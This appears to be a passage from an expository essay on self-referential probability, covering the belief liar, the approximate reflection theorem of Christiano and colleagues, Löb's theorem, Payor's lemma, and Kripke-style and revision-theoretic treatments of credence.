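2. Suppose Alice gives γ credence 0. Then she gives its negation credence 1, and on the supposition that γ is false, her credence in γ is still 0. But to suppose this is to suppose that Bea's credence in γ is at least 0.5, so deference requires a credence of at least 0.5. ∎

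The proof does not depend on whether Alice knows her own credences or whether Bea is coherent, so it applies to many principles of deference. Under Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, an agent should defer to her own future credences, and under David Lewis's Principal Principle, she should defer to objective chances. We can also let Bea's credences stand for the ones that Alice's evidence makes rational. The sentence then becomes "the rational credence in this sentence is below 0.5", and Alice cannot defer to the rational credence in it.

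Alice can fail to defer to Bea by a wide margin. If she learns that Bea's credence in γ is 0.1, she should be certain of γ, because Bea's low credence makes it true. But if she learns only that Bea's credence lies between 0.49 and 0.51, she can coherently have a credence of 0.5 in γ, which is within 0.01 of Bea's.

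## Christiano and colleagues: self-knowledge to within any margin

A coherent agent can't know its exact credence in the belief liar, but it might still know that credence to within 0.01, or to within a millionth. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues (2013) proved that a coherent agent can know all its credences to within every margin at once. According to the announcement, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, the group spent a week at a MIRI workshop proving that successive versions of Christiano's idea failed, and a day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that worked.

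MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* calls the theorem a "loophole" in Tarski's. Logicians usually respond to Tarski either with a hierarchy of languages or by letting some sentences be neither true nor false. According to the draft, the second response also leaves many harmless sentences without a truth value, and the language has no predicate for identifying them. The researchers expected probabilities to have smaller drawbacks, because we already have to treat most meaningful claims as uncertain.

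### The principle

Let P be coherent and certain of the axioms of Peano arithmetic, in a language that also contains the symbol Pr. Approximate reflection requires, for every sentence φ (including sentences that contain Pr) and all rational numbers a and b, that

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1.

If the agent's credence in φ is 0.7, it must be certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it doesn't have to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7. The principle also covers credences of 0 and 1, since a may be negative and b may exceed 1.

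The inequalities have to be strict. If we allowed the credence to equal an endpoint, we could set both a and b to 0.7, and the principle would become exact introspection.

Approximate reflection also implies that if the agent gives any positive credence to the claim that a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b, then P(φ) lies between a and b, endpoints included. If P(φ) were below a, for example, the agent would be certain that Pr(φ) < a, so it would give the claim credence 0.

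### Why such an agent exists

The proof starts with all coherent credence functions, and the goal is to find one that describes itself correctly. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the argument as follows.

1. Treat a credence function as a point with one coordinate for each sentence, namely the credence in that sentence. All coordinates lie between 0 and 1, so the points fill a cube with infinitely many dimensions. Let A be the set of points that are coherent and certain of the axioms. At this stage Pr is only a symbol, and the functions in A may hold any coherent opinions about it.
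2. The set A is convex, because a mixture of two coherent functions is coherent. It is also compact, which here means that every sequence of points in A has a subsequence that converges to a point in A. The cube has this property, and coherence survives in the limit because it consists of equations that each involve only a few coordinates.
3. For each P in A, call the sentences "a < Pr(φ) < b" for which a < P(φ) < b holds the self-description of P. Let f(P) be the set of all functions in A that are certain of every sentence in the self-description of P. A function satisfies approximate reflection exactly if it belongs to its own f(P).
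4. The set f(P) is never empty. Take the ordinary numbers and let Pr stand for P. Every sentence in the self-description is then true, so the function that gives credence 1 to whatever is true on this reading, and 0 to the rest, belongs to f(P). The set is also convex, because mixing two functions that are certain of a sentence gives another that is certain of it.
5. The map f has a closed graph. Suppose P₁, P₂, … converge to P, each Qₙ belongs to f(Pₙ), and the Qₙ converge to Q. If a < P(φ) < b, then a < Pₙ(φ) < b from some n onwards, because there is room on both sides. From then on Qₙ is certain that a < Pr(φ) < b, so Q is certain of it too. Hence Q belongs to f(P).
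6. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, in a version for infinitely many dimensions, states that a map with these properties has a fixed point, that is, a P that belongs to f(P). ∎

Step 5 would fail for exact introspection. Suppose the credences Pₙ(φ) rise towards 0.3 without reaching it. Each Qₙ assigns probability 1 to Pr(φ) < 0.3, and so does their limit Q, but exact introspection would require Q to assign probability 1 to Pr(φ) = 0.3.

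A graph for the belief liar with threshold 0.3 shows the difference between approximate reflection and exact introspection. The horizontal axis gives a credence in the sentence, and the vertical axis gives the credences that f permits in response. Below 0.3 the only permitted response is 1, and above 0.3 it is 0. At exactly 0.3, approximate reflection doesn't determine which side of 0.3 the credence falls on, so f permits every response from 0 to 1. These responses form a vertical line connecting the two levels, and the diagonal, where response equals credence, crosses it at 0.3. Exact introspection would permit only the response 0 there, leaving a gap that the diagonal would pass through without meeting the graph.

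The same proof gives a slightly stronger result if we also require every function in f(P) to assign probability 1 to the claim that Pr obeys the probability axioms. Step 4 still works because P obeys them. So an agent can satisfy approximate reflection and also be certain that it is coherent.

### The belief liar at 30 per cent

Let β be a sentence provably equivalent to Pr(β) < 0.3. If the agent's credence in β were 0.2, it would be certain that Pr(β) < 0.3, so its credence in β would have to be 1. If its credence were 0.4, it would be certain that Pr(β) > 0.3, so its credence in β would have to be 0. The same reasoning excludes every value except 0.3.

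When the agent assigns β probability 0.3, it is certain that Pr(β) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but no interval that extends to both sides of 0.3 determines whether β is true. So the agent can give credence 0.3 to the claim that Pr(β) is below 0.3, and 0.7 to the claim that it isn't. A reader of the announcement described the puzzle to a physics student, who suggested that the answer "ought to be like a delta function around 30%", with all the probability concentrated at one point. This is almost right, but some of the credence has to fall just below 0.3, because an agent that placed all of it on exactly 0.3 would be certain that β is false.

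Sentences like β also prevent the agent from being certain about everything. Suppose it gives credence 0.6 to some sentence σ, and let β′ be provably equivalent to "σ, and Pr(β′) < 0.3". By the same reasoning, its credence in β′ is 0.3, so β′ splits σ into two equally likely parts. Similar sentences can split each part again indefinitely, so no complete set of answers to all questions can have positive credence, as a participant in the 2013 discussion pointed out. An agent like Feferman's, which has only the credences 0 and 1, cannot satisfy approximate reflection.

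### Which agent, and how to find it

The theorem doesn't determine the agent's credences. For example, the truth-teller is a sentence τ that is provably equivalent to Pr(τ) > 0.5. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) finds that reflection leaves three possible credences in such a sentence, here 0, 0.5 and 1, and no obvious way to narrow them down. Nothing can rule out 0 or 1. The existence proof still works if we use only functions with P(τ) = 1, because Pr(τ) is then 1 in step 4, which makes τ true. It also works if we use only functions with P(τ) = 0. Two agents with the same axioms can therefore be certain of opposite answers and both be right about themselves.

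Another participant in the discussion found that an agent can satisfy approximate reflection and still choose the option worth less by its credences. Let G be the belief liar with threshold 0.1, so that the agent's credence in G is 0.1. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B pays $5. By the agent's credences, A is worth $9. Yet the agent can be certain that it will choose B, and judge that G is more likely than not on the supposition that it chooses A. On that supposition A is worth less than $5, so the agent chooses B. Approximate reflection doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't have to hold on a supposition to which the agent gives credence 0. The participant who gave this explanation considered the principle too weak for decision theories that compare actions by supposing that the agent performs them.

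The announcement also notes that the proof is nonconstructive, meaning it shows that a suitable P exists but not how to compute it. No program can compute a coherent P, but a program can approach one that satisfies approximate reflection, because it can detect any failure of a candidate in finitely many steps, using only approximate values. A candidate fails if it gives a theorem less than full credence, breaks one of the equations for coherence, or gives a sentence a credence between a and b without giving credence 1 to the statement that it does.

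The program can therefore take the sentences in turn and repeatedly halve the range of each credence. It guesses the lower half until it detects that every candidate there fails, then switches to the upper half. By compactness, it can detect in finite time that every candidate in a range fails. Its guesses therefore settle, as they do in the completion of arithmetic based on Feferman's idea, and the resulting P is limit-computable. So requiring approximate self-knowledge makes the agent's credences no harder to compute in the limit than requiring coherence alone.

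### The agent cannot accept the principle about itself

Approximate reflection is a fact about P that we state from outside. The agent could try to state it too, by replacing P with Pr throughout. Now let G be a sentence provably equivalent to Pr(G) < 1.

1. Suppose P(G) < 1. The agent is then certain that Pr(G) < 1, and therefore certain of G. This is a contradiction, so P(G) = 1.
2. Since G is equivalent to Pr(G) < 1, the agent is certain that Pr(G) < 1, although P(G) is 1.
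3. Suppose the agent were also certain of the general principle that, for all φ, a and b, if a < Pr(φ) < b then Pr(a < Pr(φ) < b) = 1. The case of G, with a = −1 and b = 1, would make it certain that Pr(−1 < Pr(G) < 1) = 1.
4. The sentence "−1 < Pr(G) < 1" is equivalent to G, given that credences are never negative. If the agent is certain that Pr is coherent, it must therefore be certain that Pr(G) = 1. This contradicts step 2. ∎

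An agent that is certain of its own coherence therefore gives the general principle credence 0, because the principle conflicts with something else it is certain of. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* reports a similar result, found while trying to build a logic that gave its own reflection principle a positive credence. The logic could then have improved its reasoning about itself by repeatedly conditioning on the principle, but conditioning can't raise a credence of zero. Similarly, *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses G to show that a minimal theory of self-referential probability becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom that whatever has probability 1 has probability 1 of having probability 1.

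The agent comes very close to accepting the case in step 3. For any number below 1, such as 0.999, approximate reflection makes the agent certain that Pr(Pr(G) < 1) is above that number. It denies only that the value is exactly 1. Christiano and colleagues considered weakening the principle further, but didn't know whether any useful version could be both true of the agent and accepted by it.

### No weight on the ordinary numbers

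Since P(G) = 1, approximate reflection implies that, for each positive integer n, the agent is certain that Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n. But it is also certain that Pr(G) < 1, and any number below 1 is at most 1 − 1/n for some n. So the agent is certain that the inequality Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n fails for some n, even though it is certain of the inequality for each particular n.

Gaifman's condition would require the agent to be certain of the universal claim as well. Its credence in that claim is 0, so the condition fails by the largest possible amount. In arithmetic alone, the condition conflicted with having a formula that defines the agent's credences. Here the credences are represented by a new symbol instead, and the condition still fails for every coherent agent that satisfies approximate reflection.

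The agent's credences correspond to a probability distribution over models, and this distribution gives the standard model of arithmetic probability 0. For each ordinary number n, the agent assigns probability 1 to the sentence saying that Pr(G) is less than 1 by an amount smaller than 1/n. There are only countably many of these sentences, so with probability 1 a randomly drawn model satisfies them all. In such a model, the gap between Pr(G) and 1 is positive but smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. The model must contain an infinitely large number to express so small a gap, so it is nonstandard.

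One participant in the discussion suggested thinking of such a value as an endless series of approximations, but admitted that the idea was handwavy. If an agent's successive credences in G are 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, they always stay below 1 but eventually exceed any given threshold below 1.

Some agents that satisfy approximate reflection are right about Goldbach's conjecture and every other question of pure arithmetic, and go wrong only about sentences that mention their own credences. This follows because the existence proof works for any axioms that are true of the ordinary numbers however we interpret Pr, and these include every true sentence that doesn't contain Pr. However, no program can produce estimates that converge to such an agent's credences, because arithmetical truth would then be definable in arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out.

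### McGee's theorem

An older result about truth has the same pattern. Vann McGee (1985), in *How Truthlike Can a Predicate Be?*, considered theories that extend arithmetic with a predicate "true" and meet four conditions:

- if the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true;
- if a conditional and its "if" part are true, so is its "then" part;
- a sentence and its negation are never both true;
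- if every instance of a generalisation about numbers is true, so is the generalisation.

McGee proved that every such theory is ω-inconsistent. This means that for some property, the theory proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, and so on, but also proves that some number lacks it. Such a theory may be free of contradiction, but it can't be true of the ordinary numbers.

The proof uses an infinite sequence of sentences. The first is γ, and each later sentence is the claim that the one before it is true. The diagonal lemma lets us choose γ so that it is provably equivalent to the claim that some sentence in the sequence is not true.

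1. Suppose γ is false. Then every sentence in the series is true, including γ itself.
2. For each sentence in the series, the claim that it is true is the next sentence, which is also true. By the fourth condition, it is then true that every sentence in the series is true. This is equivalent to the negation of γ, so the negation of γ is true. By the third condition, γ and its negation can't both be true, so we have a contradiction.
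3. The theory therefore proves γ. By the first condition it proves that γ is true, then that "γ is true" is true, and so on through the whole series. But γ is equivalent to the claim that some sentence in the series isn't true. ∎

The agent that is certain of G accepts every instance of a generalisation but rejects the generalisation itself, as McGee's theory does. The instances in McGee's theory come from an endless series of sentences, while the agent's come from a single sentence with ever narrower margins.

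### Giving up countable additivity instead

We can avoid nonstandard models by describing the same credences differently. If an agent is certain of every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers under every interpretation of Pr, we can use only worlds whose numbers are the ordinary ones and which differ in the values of Pr. We give the set of worlds where φ is true the weight P(φ). Each set gets a single weight because the agent is certain that sentences true in the same worlds are equivalent. The weight of a union of finitely many non-overlapping sets is the sum of their weights, and the weights satisfy a version of approximate reflection.

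But the weights of infinitely many sets may not add up to the weight of their union. The worlds with Pr(G) < 1 have a total weight of 1. Each of them has Pr(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n for some n, but for any given n, the worlds with Pr(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n have weight 0. This resembles a lottery with one ticket for each whole number, in which every ticket has zero chance of winning but one is certain to win.

The finitely additive alternative doesn't change any of the agent's credences, so Gaifman's condition still fails. It also exposes the agent to a sure loss, though only through infinitely many bets. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket for a dollar that pays a dollar if Pr(G) < 1. For each n, the agent also gives the bookmaker a free ticket that pays a dollar if n is the first number with Pr(G) ≤ 1 − 1/n. If Pr(G) < 1, the agent's ticket pays a dollar, but so does exactly one of the bookmaker's. If Pr(G)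 = 1, no ticket pays. The agent loses a dollar in both cases. I think this version is mainly useful for showing where the trouble comes from, since it keeps the ordinary numbers only by weakening the idea of probability.

### Löb's theorem and self-trust

The 2013 work began as an attempt to solve a problem about trust. Löb's theorem states that if Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ", it already proves φ. So Peano arithmetic can prove that its proofs of φ are reliable only when it can also prove φ. If φ is "0 = 1", this is Gödel's result that a consistent arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. We can add what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* calls reflection principles, axioms that express part of the soundness of Peano arithmetic, but Löb's theorem then applies to the extended theory.

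Yudkowsky and his colleagues were interested in machines that rewrite their own code. If a machine adopted a new version of itself only after proving that version's mathematics sound, it would have to use weaker mathematics in each new version. According to the announcement, the new theorem doesn't remove this obstacle. Removing it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked account of a self-modifying agent that uses it.

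Stuart Armstrong asked in April 2013 whether Löb's theorem has a counterpart for high credence. It would state that if an agent is certain of "if Pr(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ", it is certain of φ. This is false for an agent with approximate reflection, and the sentence "0 = 1" is a counterexample. The agent gives that sentence credence 0, so it is certain that Pr(0 = 1) < 0.9. A conditional whose "if" part is false is true, so the agent is also certain of "if Pr(0 = 1) ≥ 0.9, then 0 = 1", but it isn't certain that 0 = 1.

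Armstrong also found the step where Löb's proof fails. The proof uses the fact that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. The corresponding step for credences loses a small margin. For example, if Pr(L) is at least 0.95 for some sentence L, we may only be able to conclude that the agent is almost certain that Pr(L) is at least 0.94. To use this step, we therefore have to choose an L equivalent to "if Pr(L) ≥ 0.94, then φ". The rest of the argument proves only that if Pr(L) ≥ 0.95, then φ. This is weaker than L, so the proof can't conclude L, however small the lost margin is.

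As a result, the agent can trust itself to a reasonable degree. For every sentence φ, its credence in "if Pr(φ) ≥ 0.9, then φ" is at least 0.9. If its credence in φ is at least 0.9, its credence in the conditional is too, because φ implies the conditional. If its credence in φ is lower, it is certain that the "if" part is false, and so certain that the conditional is true. But the agent can only trust itself this way one sentence at a time, and it still can't accept the general principle that describes its self-knowledge.

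The *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* post shows what the agent has to believe to avoid Löb's conclusion. Let L be provably equivalent to "if Pr(L) > 0, then I am certain that Santa Claus exists", and suppose the agent gives L positive credence. By reflection it is certain that Pr(L) > 0, so it gives positive credence to being certain that Santa exists. By the converse form of the principle, it is then certain that he exists. An agent that isn't certain that Santa exists must therefore give L credence 0. This makes L true, because its "if" part is false, yet the agent is certain that L is false. It is therefore certain that its credence in L is positive, when that credence is actually 0. The error is infinitesimally small, as it was with G.

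### Payor's lemma

Researchers also wanted to use Löb's theorem to show that agents who can reason about each other would cooperate. For credences, they have turned to a simpler relative called Payor's lemma. If a theory proves that □(□x → x) implies x, where □x means "x is provable", then the theory proves x. The lemma's proof doesn't need a self-referential sentence or the step that fails in the probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

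Abram Demski's *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* proves the lemma with □x read as "Pr(x) is above c", for a fixed number c between 0 and 1. The proof assumes only that if the theory proves x, it also proves that Pr(x) = 1, and that if it proves that x implies y, it also proves that Pr(x) is at most Pr(y). Demski noted that these assumptions are consistent by themselves, since they allow every sentence to have probability 1, but he left open whether they remain consistent when the other rules of probability are added.

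Kumar (2023), in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, tried to settle the matter by deriving the lemma in the logic of Christiano and colleagues, which is known to be consistent. The derivation treated a credence of 1 as equivalent to provability. Demski objected that the two differ, because G has credence 1 but is neither provable nor true. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused but standing by some of its core intuitions.

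The objection is correct, but we can still prove a version of the lemma that mentions only certainty. Let □x mean Pr(x) > 0.9, and take an agent that satisfies approximate reflection and is certain of its own coherence. Suppose the agent is certain that □(□x → x) implies x.

1. The sentence x implies "□x → x", so the agent is certain that Pr(x) is at most Pr(□x → x). It is therefore certain that □x implies □(□x → x).
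2. By assumption it is certain that □(□x → x) implies x. So it is certain that □x → x.
3. Its credence in "□x → x" is 1, which is above 0.9. By approximate reflection, it is certain of □(□x → x).
4. By assumption again, it is certain of x. ∎

The loss of a small margin does no harm in step 3, because there is plenty of room between 0.9 and 1.

In the intended application, x is the claim that every member of a group will cooperate. Each member cooperates if it is confident enough that general confidence in x would make x true. With this version of the lemma, an agent of this kind that is certain of these rules becomes certain that everyone will cooperate. Its certainty does not guarantee that they will, since such an agent can also be certain of falsehoods like G. Demski made a related point about one variant of the argument, in which the conclusion concerns only the agents' credences and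 we have to assume that these are any good. The *Payor's Lemma* page on the wiki of the forum LessWrong, last edited in May 2026, still lists a probabilistic generalisation only as a possibility.

### Is Tarski's limit a matter of precision?

Christiano and colleagues end their draft by suggesting that Tarski's theorem arises partly because complete certainty requires infinite precision. Two objections to the theorem raised in the 2013 discussion bear on this claim.

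The first objection was that approximate reflection runs in only one direction, from the agent's credences to its beliefs about them. An agent might then satisfy it trivially by accepting every claim of the form "a < Pr(φ) < b". One of the authors replied that a coherent agent can't do this, because it can't be certain both that Pr(φ) is below 0.7 and that it is above 0.7. The converse therefore holds except at the endpoints. The author was happy with this exception and compared it to programming, where one doesn't rely on exact comparisons between rounded decimals. The reply seems sufficient for single credences.

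The second objection was that the theorem doesn't define P in the original language. It only adds a symbol Pr and shows, from outside, that P and Pr match. The search procedure described above partly answers this, because a limit-computable P has a definition in arithmetic. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent is certain that Pr and the function defined this way are the same. The agent knows its credences under the name Pr, but may be mistaken about what the program that produces them will do in the long run.

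Exact introspection fails because it demands perfect precision, and the belief liar is harmless once we allow an arbitrarily small error. Precision doesn't explain Tarski's theorem in the same way, because Pr stands for the agent's confidence rather than truth. Allowing a small error also doesn't help if credences must satisfy Gaifman's condition, since no formula of arithmetic can then give them even to within a quarter. A small error can also lead to a large one. Read as a claim about P, "for every n, Pr(G) > 1 − 1/n" is true, because P(G) = 1. The agent's error about Pr(G) is smaller than any fraction we can name, but it makes the agent certain that this true generalisation is false.

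## Kripke-style and axiomatic theories: ranges of credence and restricted principles

Approximate reflection keeps a precise credence for every sentence and gives up some self-knowledge. Other theories adapt logicians' treatments of the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", to credence. *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2024) explains that theories of truth have to choose between two plausible principles. Factivity is the axiom that if φ is true, then φ. Necessitation is the rule that from a proof of φ, we may conclude that φ is true. Together they lead to a contradiction. Theories that follow Saul Kripke give up Necessitation, and theories that follow Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard give up Factivity. Both approaches have counterparts for credence.

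### Kripke's method

Kripke's theory of 1975 imitates someone who works out which sentences are true, starting from facts that don't involve truth.

1. Start with no verdict on any claim about truth.
2. Once φ has a verdict, give "φ is true" the same one. Since 0 = 0, the sentence "'0 = 0' is true" is true, and in the next round so is the claim that this sentence is true.
3. Combine verdicts by the strong Kleene rules. The sentence "φ or ψ" is true as soon as one part is true, false once both are false, and otherwise has no verdict.
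4. Repeat. New verdicts never overturn old ones, so the collection only grows. At some point, perhaps after infinitely many rounds, it stops growing. This is a fixed point.

The liar sentence never receives a truth value this way, because "the liar is true" would have to receive one first, and that sentence can receive one only after the liar does.

### A range for the belief liar

*How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2015) applies the method to models made of possible worlds. Each world contains the ordinary numbers and fixes all facts that don't involve truth or credence. At each world, the agent spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds she might be in. Caie had described a less general construction of this kind in his dissertation.

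In her example, an urn holds 30 yellow, 30 blue and 30 red balls. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent only whether it is yellow. There are three worlds, one for each colour. In the yellow world, the agent gives yellow a weight of 1. In the blue and red worlds, it gives 0.5 each to blue and red.

At a given world, "Pr(φ) ≥ r" becomes true once the worlds where φ is true have a total weight of at least r. It becomes false once the worlds where φ is false have a total weight of more than 1 − r, because the credence then can't reach r however φ is later decided at the remaining worlds. So in the blue world, the agent's credence that the ball is blue is 0.5, and in the next round she is certain that her credence is 0.5.

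The belief liar β is equivalent to Pr(β) < 0.5. At the start it has no truth value at any world. It could become true in the blue world only if the worlds where it is already false had a total weight above 0.5, and false only if the worlds where it is already true had a total weight of at least 0.5. There are no worlds of either kind, so the first round leaves β without a truth value, and every later round does the same.

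The lowest credence the verdicts allow in a sentence is the weight of the worlds where it is true. The highest is 1 minus the weight of the worlds where it is false. In the blue world, this gives the following ranges.

| Sentence | Yellow world | Blue world | Red world | Credence in the blue world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ball is blue | false | true | false | 0.5 |
| β | none | none | none | 0 to 1 |
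| The ball is blue, or β | none | true | none | 0.5 to 1 |
| The ball is blue, and β | false | none | false | 0 to 0.5 |
| β or not β | none | none | none | 0 to 1 |

The theory therefore drops the demand for a single credence only for sentences whose verdicts never trace back to other facts. It keeps correctness about the numbers. Campbell-Moore proves that if the weights are countably additive, both ends of the ranges satisfy Gaifman's condition. Because of the sentence G, equivalent to Pr(G) < 1, the agent of Christiano and colleagues had to give the ordinary numbers no weight. Here G gets the range from 0 to 1 and doesn't cause this problem. But the agent is also right about every sentence of pure arithmetic, so by Tarski's theorem no program can even approach her credences.

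A model can have several fixed points. Suppose there are two worlds, and at each of them the agent is certain that she is in the other. Kripke's procedure again assigns β no truth value. But β is true in the first world and false in the second at another fixed point, and a third reverses these values. Both of these fixed points give the agent a precise credence in β, but she is completely wrong about what it is. Where β is true, for example, her credence in it is 0, and she is certain that it is 1. The urn model has no such alternative fixed points, because the agent there is certain which weights she has.

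### Introspection stated through truth

Campbell-Moore turns a fixed point into an ordinary classical model by letting a sentence of the form "Pr(φ) ≥ r" or "φ is true" hold only if the procedure made it true. In her notation, "Pr(φ) < r" means that the credence in "not φ" is above 1 − r. Therefore, neither "Pr(β) ≥ 0.5" nor "Pr(β) < 0.5" holds in the urn model.

This causes trouble for exact introspection about credences that fall short of a threshold. It is not the case that Pr(β) ≥ 0.5, but the agent isn't certain of this, since the claim has no verdict at any world. Campbell-Moore restates the principle with a truth predicate:

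- if "Pr(φ) ≥ r" is true, the agent is certain that Pr(φ) ≥ r;
- if "it is not the case that Pr(φ) ≥ r" is true, the agent is certain that it is not the case that Pr(φ) ≥ r.

The restated principle holds at every fixed point of a model in which, as in the urn example, the agent gives all her weight to worlds where her weights are the same as her actual ones. If "Pr(φ) ≥ r" is true at her world, then the worlds where φ is true have a total weight of at least r. She has the same weights at every world to which she gives positive weight, so "Pr(φ) ≥ r" is true at all of them, and she is certain of it. The same reasoning works for the negative claim. Since such models exist, the principle is consistent with the rest of the theory.

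Both conditionals hold trivially for β, because neither claim about Pr(β) is true. The restatement therefore avoids the impossibility proof by not applying to the sentence that the proof uses. Campbell-Moore defends the restatement with an idea from Johannes Stern's work on necessity, that principles about other notions should rely on the truth predicate to pass between a sentence and a claim about that sentence. She also notes that introspection holds without the truth predicate if we restrict it to positive claims, but she finds that restriction unsystematic.

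The defence seems fair, since the agent knows exactly what her credence is whenever it is precise, and when she has only a range there is no exact value to know. But it doesn't fully answer Caie's argument, which was about an agent with a precise credence in β.

### Weak reasoning inside the theory

The last row of the table shows the main drawback. A coherent agent is certain of "β or not β", but here her credence in it could be anything from 0 to 1, and so could her credence in "β and not β". Campbell-Moore shows that each end of the range obeys probability rules adapted to a non-classical logic, but the agent is no longer classically coherent.

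The theory that describes the agent is classical, so it proves "β or not β" even though she isn't certain of it. Necessitation therefore fails. If she adopted the theory as her own view of herself, she would assert theorems that she isn't certain of.

In her thesis, Campbell-Moore develops a variant with a different rule for combining verdicts, under which a sentence is true if it comes out true on every acceptable way of filling in the missing verdicts. "β or not β" is therefore true although neither half has a verdict. The agent's state then resembles imprecise credence, a set of probability functions instead of one. Campbell-Moore sees this as a new argument for imprecise credences because, unlike precise ones, they extend easily to self-referential sentences.

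The variant resolves the complaint about logic but still doesn't give the agent a precise credence in β to act on. For example, if the agent can buy a ticket for 40 cents that pays one dollar if β is true, a credence range from 0 to 1 doesn't determine whether the price is good.

The strong Kleene version also has no account of conditional credence, so the agent can't update by conditioning. Campbell-Moore doubts that one can add a good account in the same style, and suggests that the variant might do better. For a theory of learning, this gap matters more than the odd credences in β, because it also affects beliefs about the urn.

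### A completeness theorem with infinitely long proofs

Campbell-Moore also gives axioms for reasoning about these models. They include Peano arithmetic, rules for truth that match the strong Kleene verdicts, and the additivity law that the credences in "φ or ψ" and "φ and ψ" add up to the same total as the credences in φ and ψ. Under another rule, if the axioms prove that φ's truth implies ψ's, then the credence in ψ is at least the credence in φ.

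Everything the axioms prove holds in all the models at consistent fixed points, where no sentence is both true and false. To get the converse, that whatever holds in all of them has a proof, she adds the ω-rule, which lets us conclude "for every n, φ(n)" from the infinitely many premises φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on. She needs this rule because the models contain only the ordinary natural numbers, and finite proofs can't exclude nonstandard ones. The completeness proof builds a single model whose worlds are sets of sentences, each as large as consistency allows and closed under the ω-rule.

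The completeness theorem relies on the ω-rule, which has infinitely many premises, so no reasoner could use the proof system it describes. But the rule is needed only to pin down the standard natural numbers. Campbell-Moore also proves that, if we assume those numbers, a list of axioms that a program can write out picks out exactly the consistent fixed points. The objection therefore applies to any theory that requires the standard model, including Gaifman and Snir's, whether or not the theory involves self-reference.

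### Credence as frequency under revision

The revision theory of truth, due to Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap, starts with a guess about which sentences are true, even where no verdict is forced, and then revises it repeatedly. Each new guess consists of the sentences that hold when "true" is interpreted according to the previous guess. "'0 = 0' is true" soon stops changing value, while the liar changes value at every stage.

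In 2008 Hannes Leitgeb proposed taking a sentence's probability to be the share of stages at which it holds. The liar then has probability 1/2. The same value follows from a principle he calls Probabilistic Convention T, on which a sentence φ always has the same probability as "φ is true". If the liar has probability x, so does "the liar is true". The liar is the negation of that claim, so x = 1 − x.

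In 2012 Leitgeb extended the approach to sentences about probability. In one version, which Campbell-Moore discusses in her thesis, the credence at each stage is the share of earlier stages at which the sentence was true. Suppose the agent starts with credence 0 in β. Then β is true, so her next credence is 1, which makes β false. Her credences then run 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and so on, approaching 0.5. The forecasts of the Bayesian with a uniform prior followed a similar pattern when the weather always contradicted them.

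Suppose the agent's credences after all these stages are the limits of the shares. She then has a credence of 0.5 in β and also in the claim that Pr(β) < 0.5, which held at half of the stages. But she is certain that Pr(β) lies between 0.49 and 0.51, since this held at all but finitely many stages. For β, she therefore has the approximate self-knowledge that Christiano and colleagues require. She lacks exact introspection, and her credences violate Gaifman's condition, as Campbell-Moore points out about Leitgeb's construction. With McGee's sentence, for example, she is certain that some number has a particular property but, for every n, has zero credence that any of the first n numbers has it.

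Stopping after the finite stages can also give the wrong answer about truth. One example is the claim that "0 = 0" is true, that it is true that it is true, and so on without end. If we start by counting nothing as true, only finitely many steps of this series count as true at each finite stage. The whole claim is therefore false at every finite stage and gets probability 0, though it is clearly correct. Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb (2019), in *Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth*, continue the revisions past all finite stages, and the claim becomes true soon after the first infinite stage and stays true.

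Over such long sequences, "the share of stages" has no obvious meaning, and even over the finite stages it may not exist. If a sentence changes its value only at stages 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, its share keeps moving between about 1/3 or less and 2/3 or more. Campbell-Moore and colleagues therefore look at all finite samples of stages. They use an ultrafilter, a rule under which, for every collection of samples, either the collection or its complement counts as containing "enough" samples, but not both. A sentence has probability r if, for every margin, its share is within that margin of r in enough samples.

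This construction gives every sentence a probability and preserves the ordinary rules for finitely many alternatives. It doesn't preserve countable additivity, but the article also gives a version with infinitesimal probabilities that satisfies a strong additivity law for infinite collections. The drawback of both versions is that the probabilities depend on which ultrafilter we choose. The axiom of choice implies that useful ultrafilters exist, but it doesn't provide an explicit example.

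Campbell-Moore and colleagues reply by narrowing the choice of ultrafilter. If it favours samples made of long unbroken runs of stages, the liar gets 1/2, and a sentence that repeats the pattern true, true, false gets 2/3. Other reasonable conditions conflict. For example, every stage can't make some difference if early stages, where the guesses are still crude, should make none. Under some versions of the theory, all sentences eventually repeat their patterns together, and for these they suggest giving equal weight to the stages from the start of the repetition to the end of its first cycle. This makes the choice less arbitrary but not unique.

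The 2019 article is also limited as an account of belief because its language contains a truth predicate but no symbol for probability, which it leaves for future work. It describes its probabilities as "semantic" values of sentences, not degrees of belief, although it suggests that an agent who knew the values should match her credences to them. The version in Campbell-Moore's thesis is more relevant to the belief liar. In that version, the agent keeps classical logic and ordinary probability at each stage, but no stage is clearly the correct one.

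### Axioms for an agent that is certain of its theory

Cieśliński and colleagues make the opposite choice, keeping Necessitation and dropping Factivity. Factivity is not plausible for credence, because an agent can be certain of something false. Necessitation, the rule that whatever the theory proves gets credence 1, is close to the usual axiom that necessary truths have probability 1. Their basic system, RKf, combines Necessitation with classical logic, the finite rules of probability, and the requirement that a purely mathematical sentence gets credence 1 exactly if it is true. A second system, RKσ, adds Gaifman's condition.

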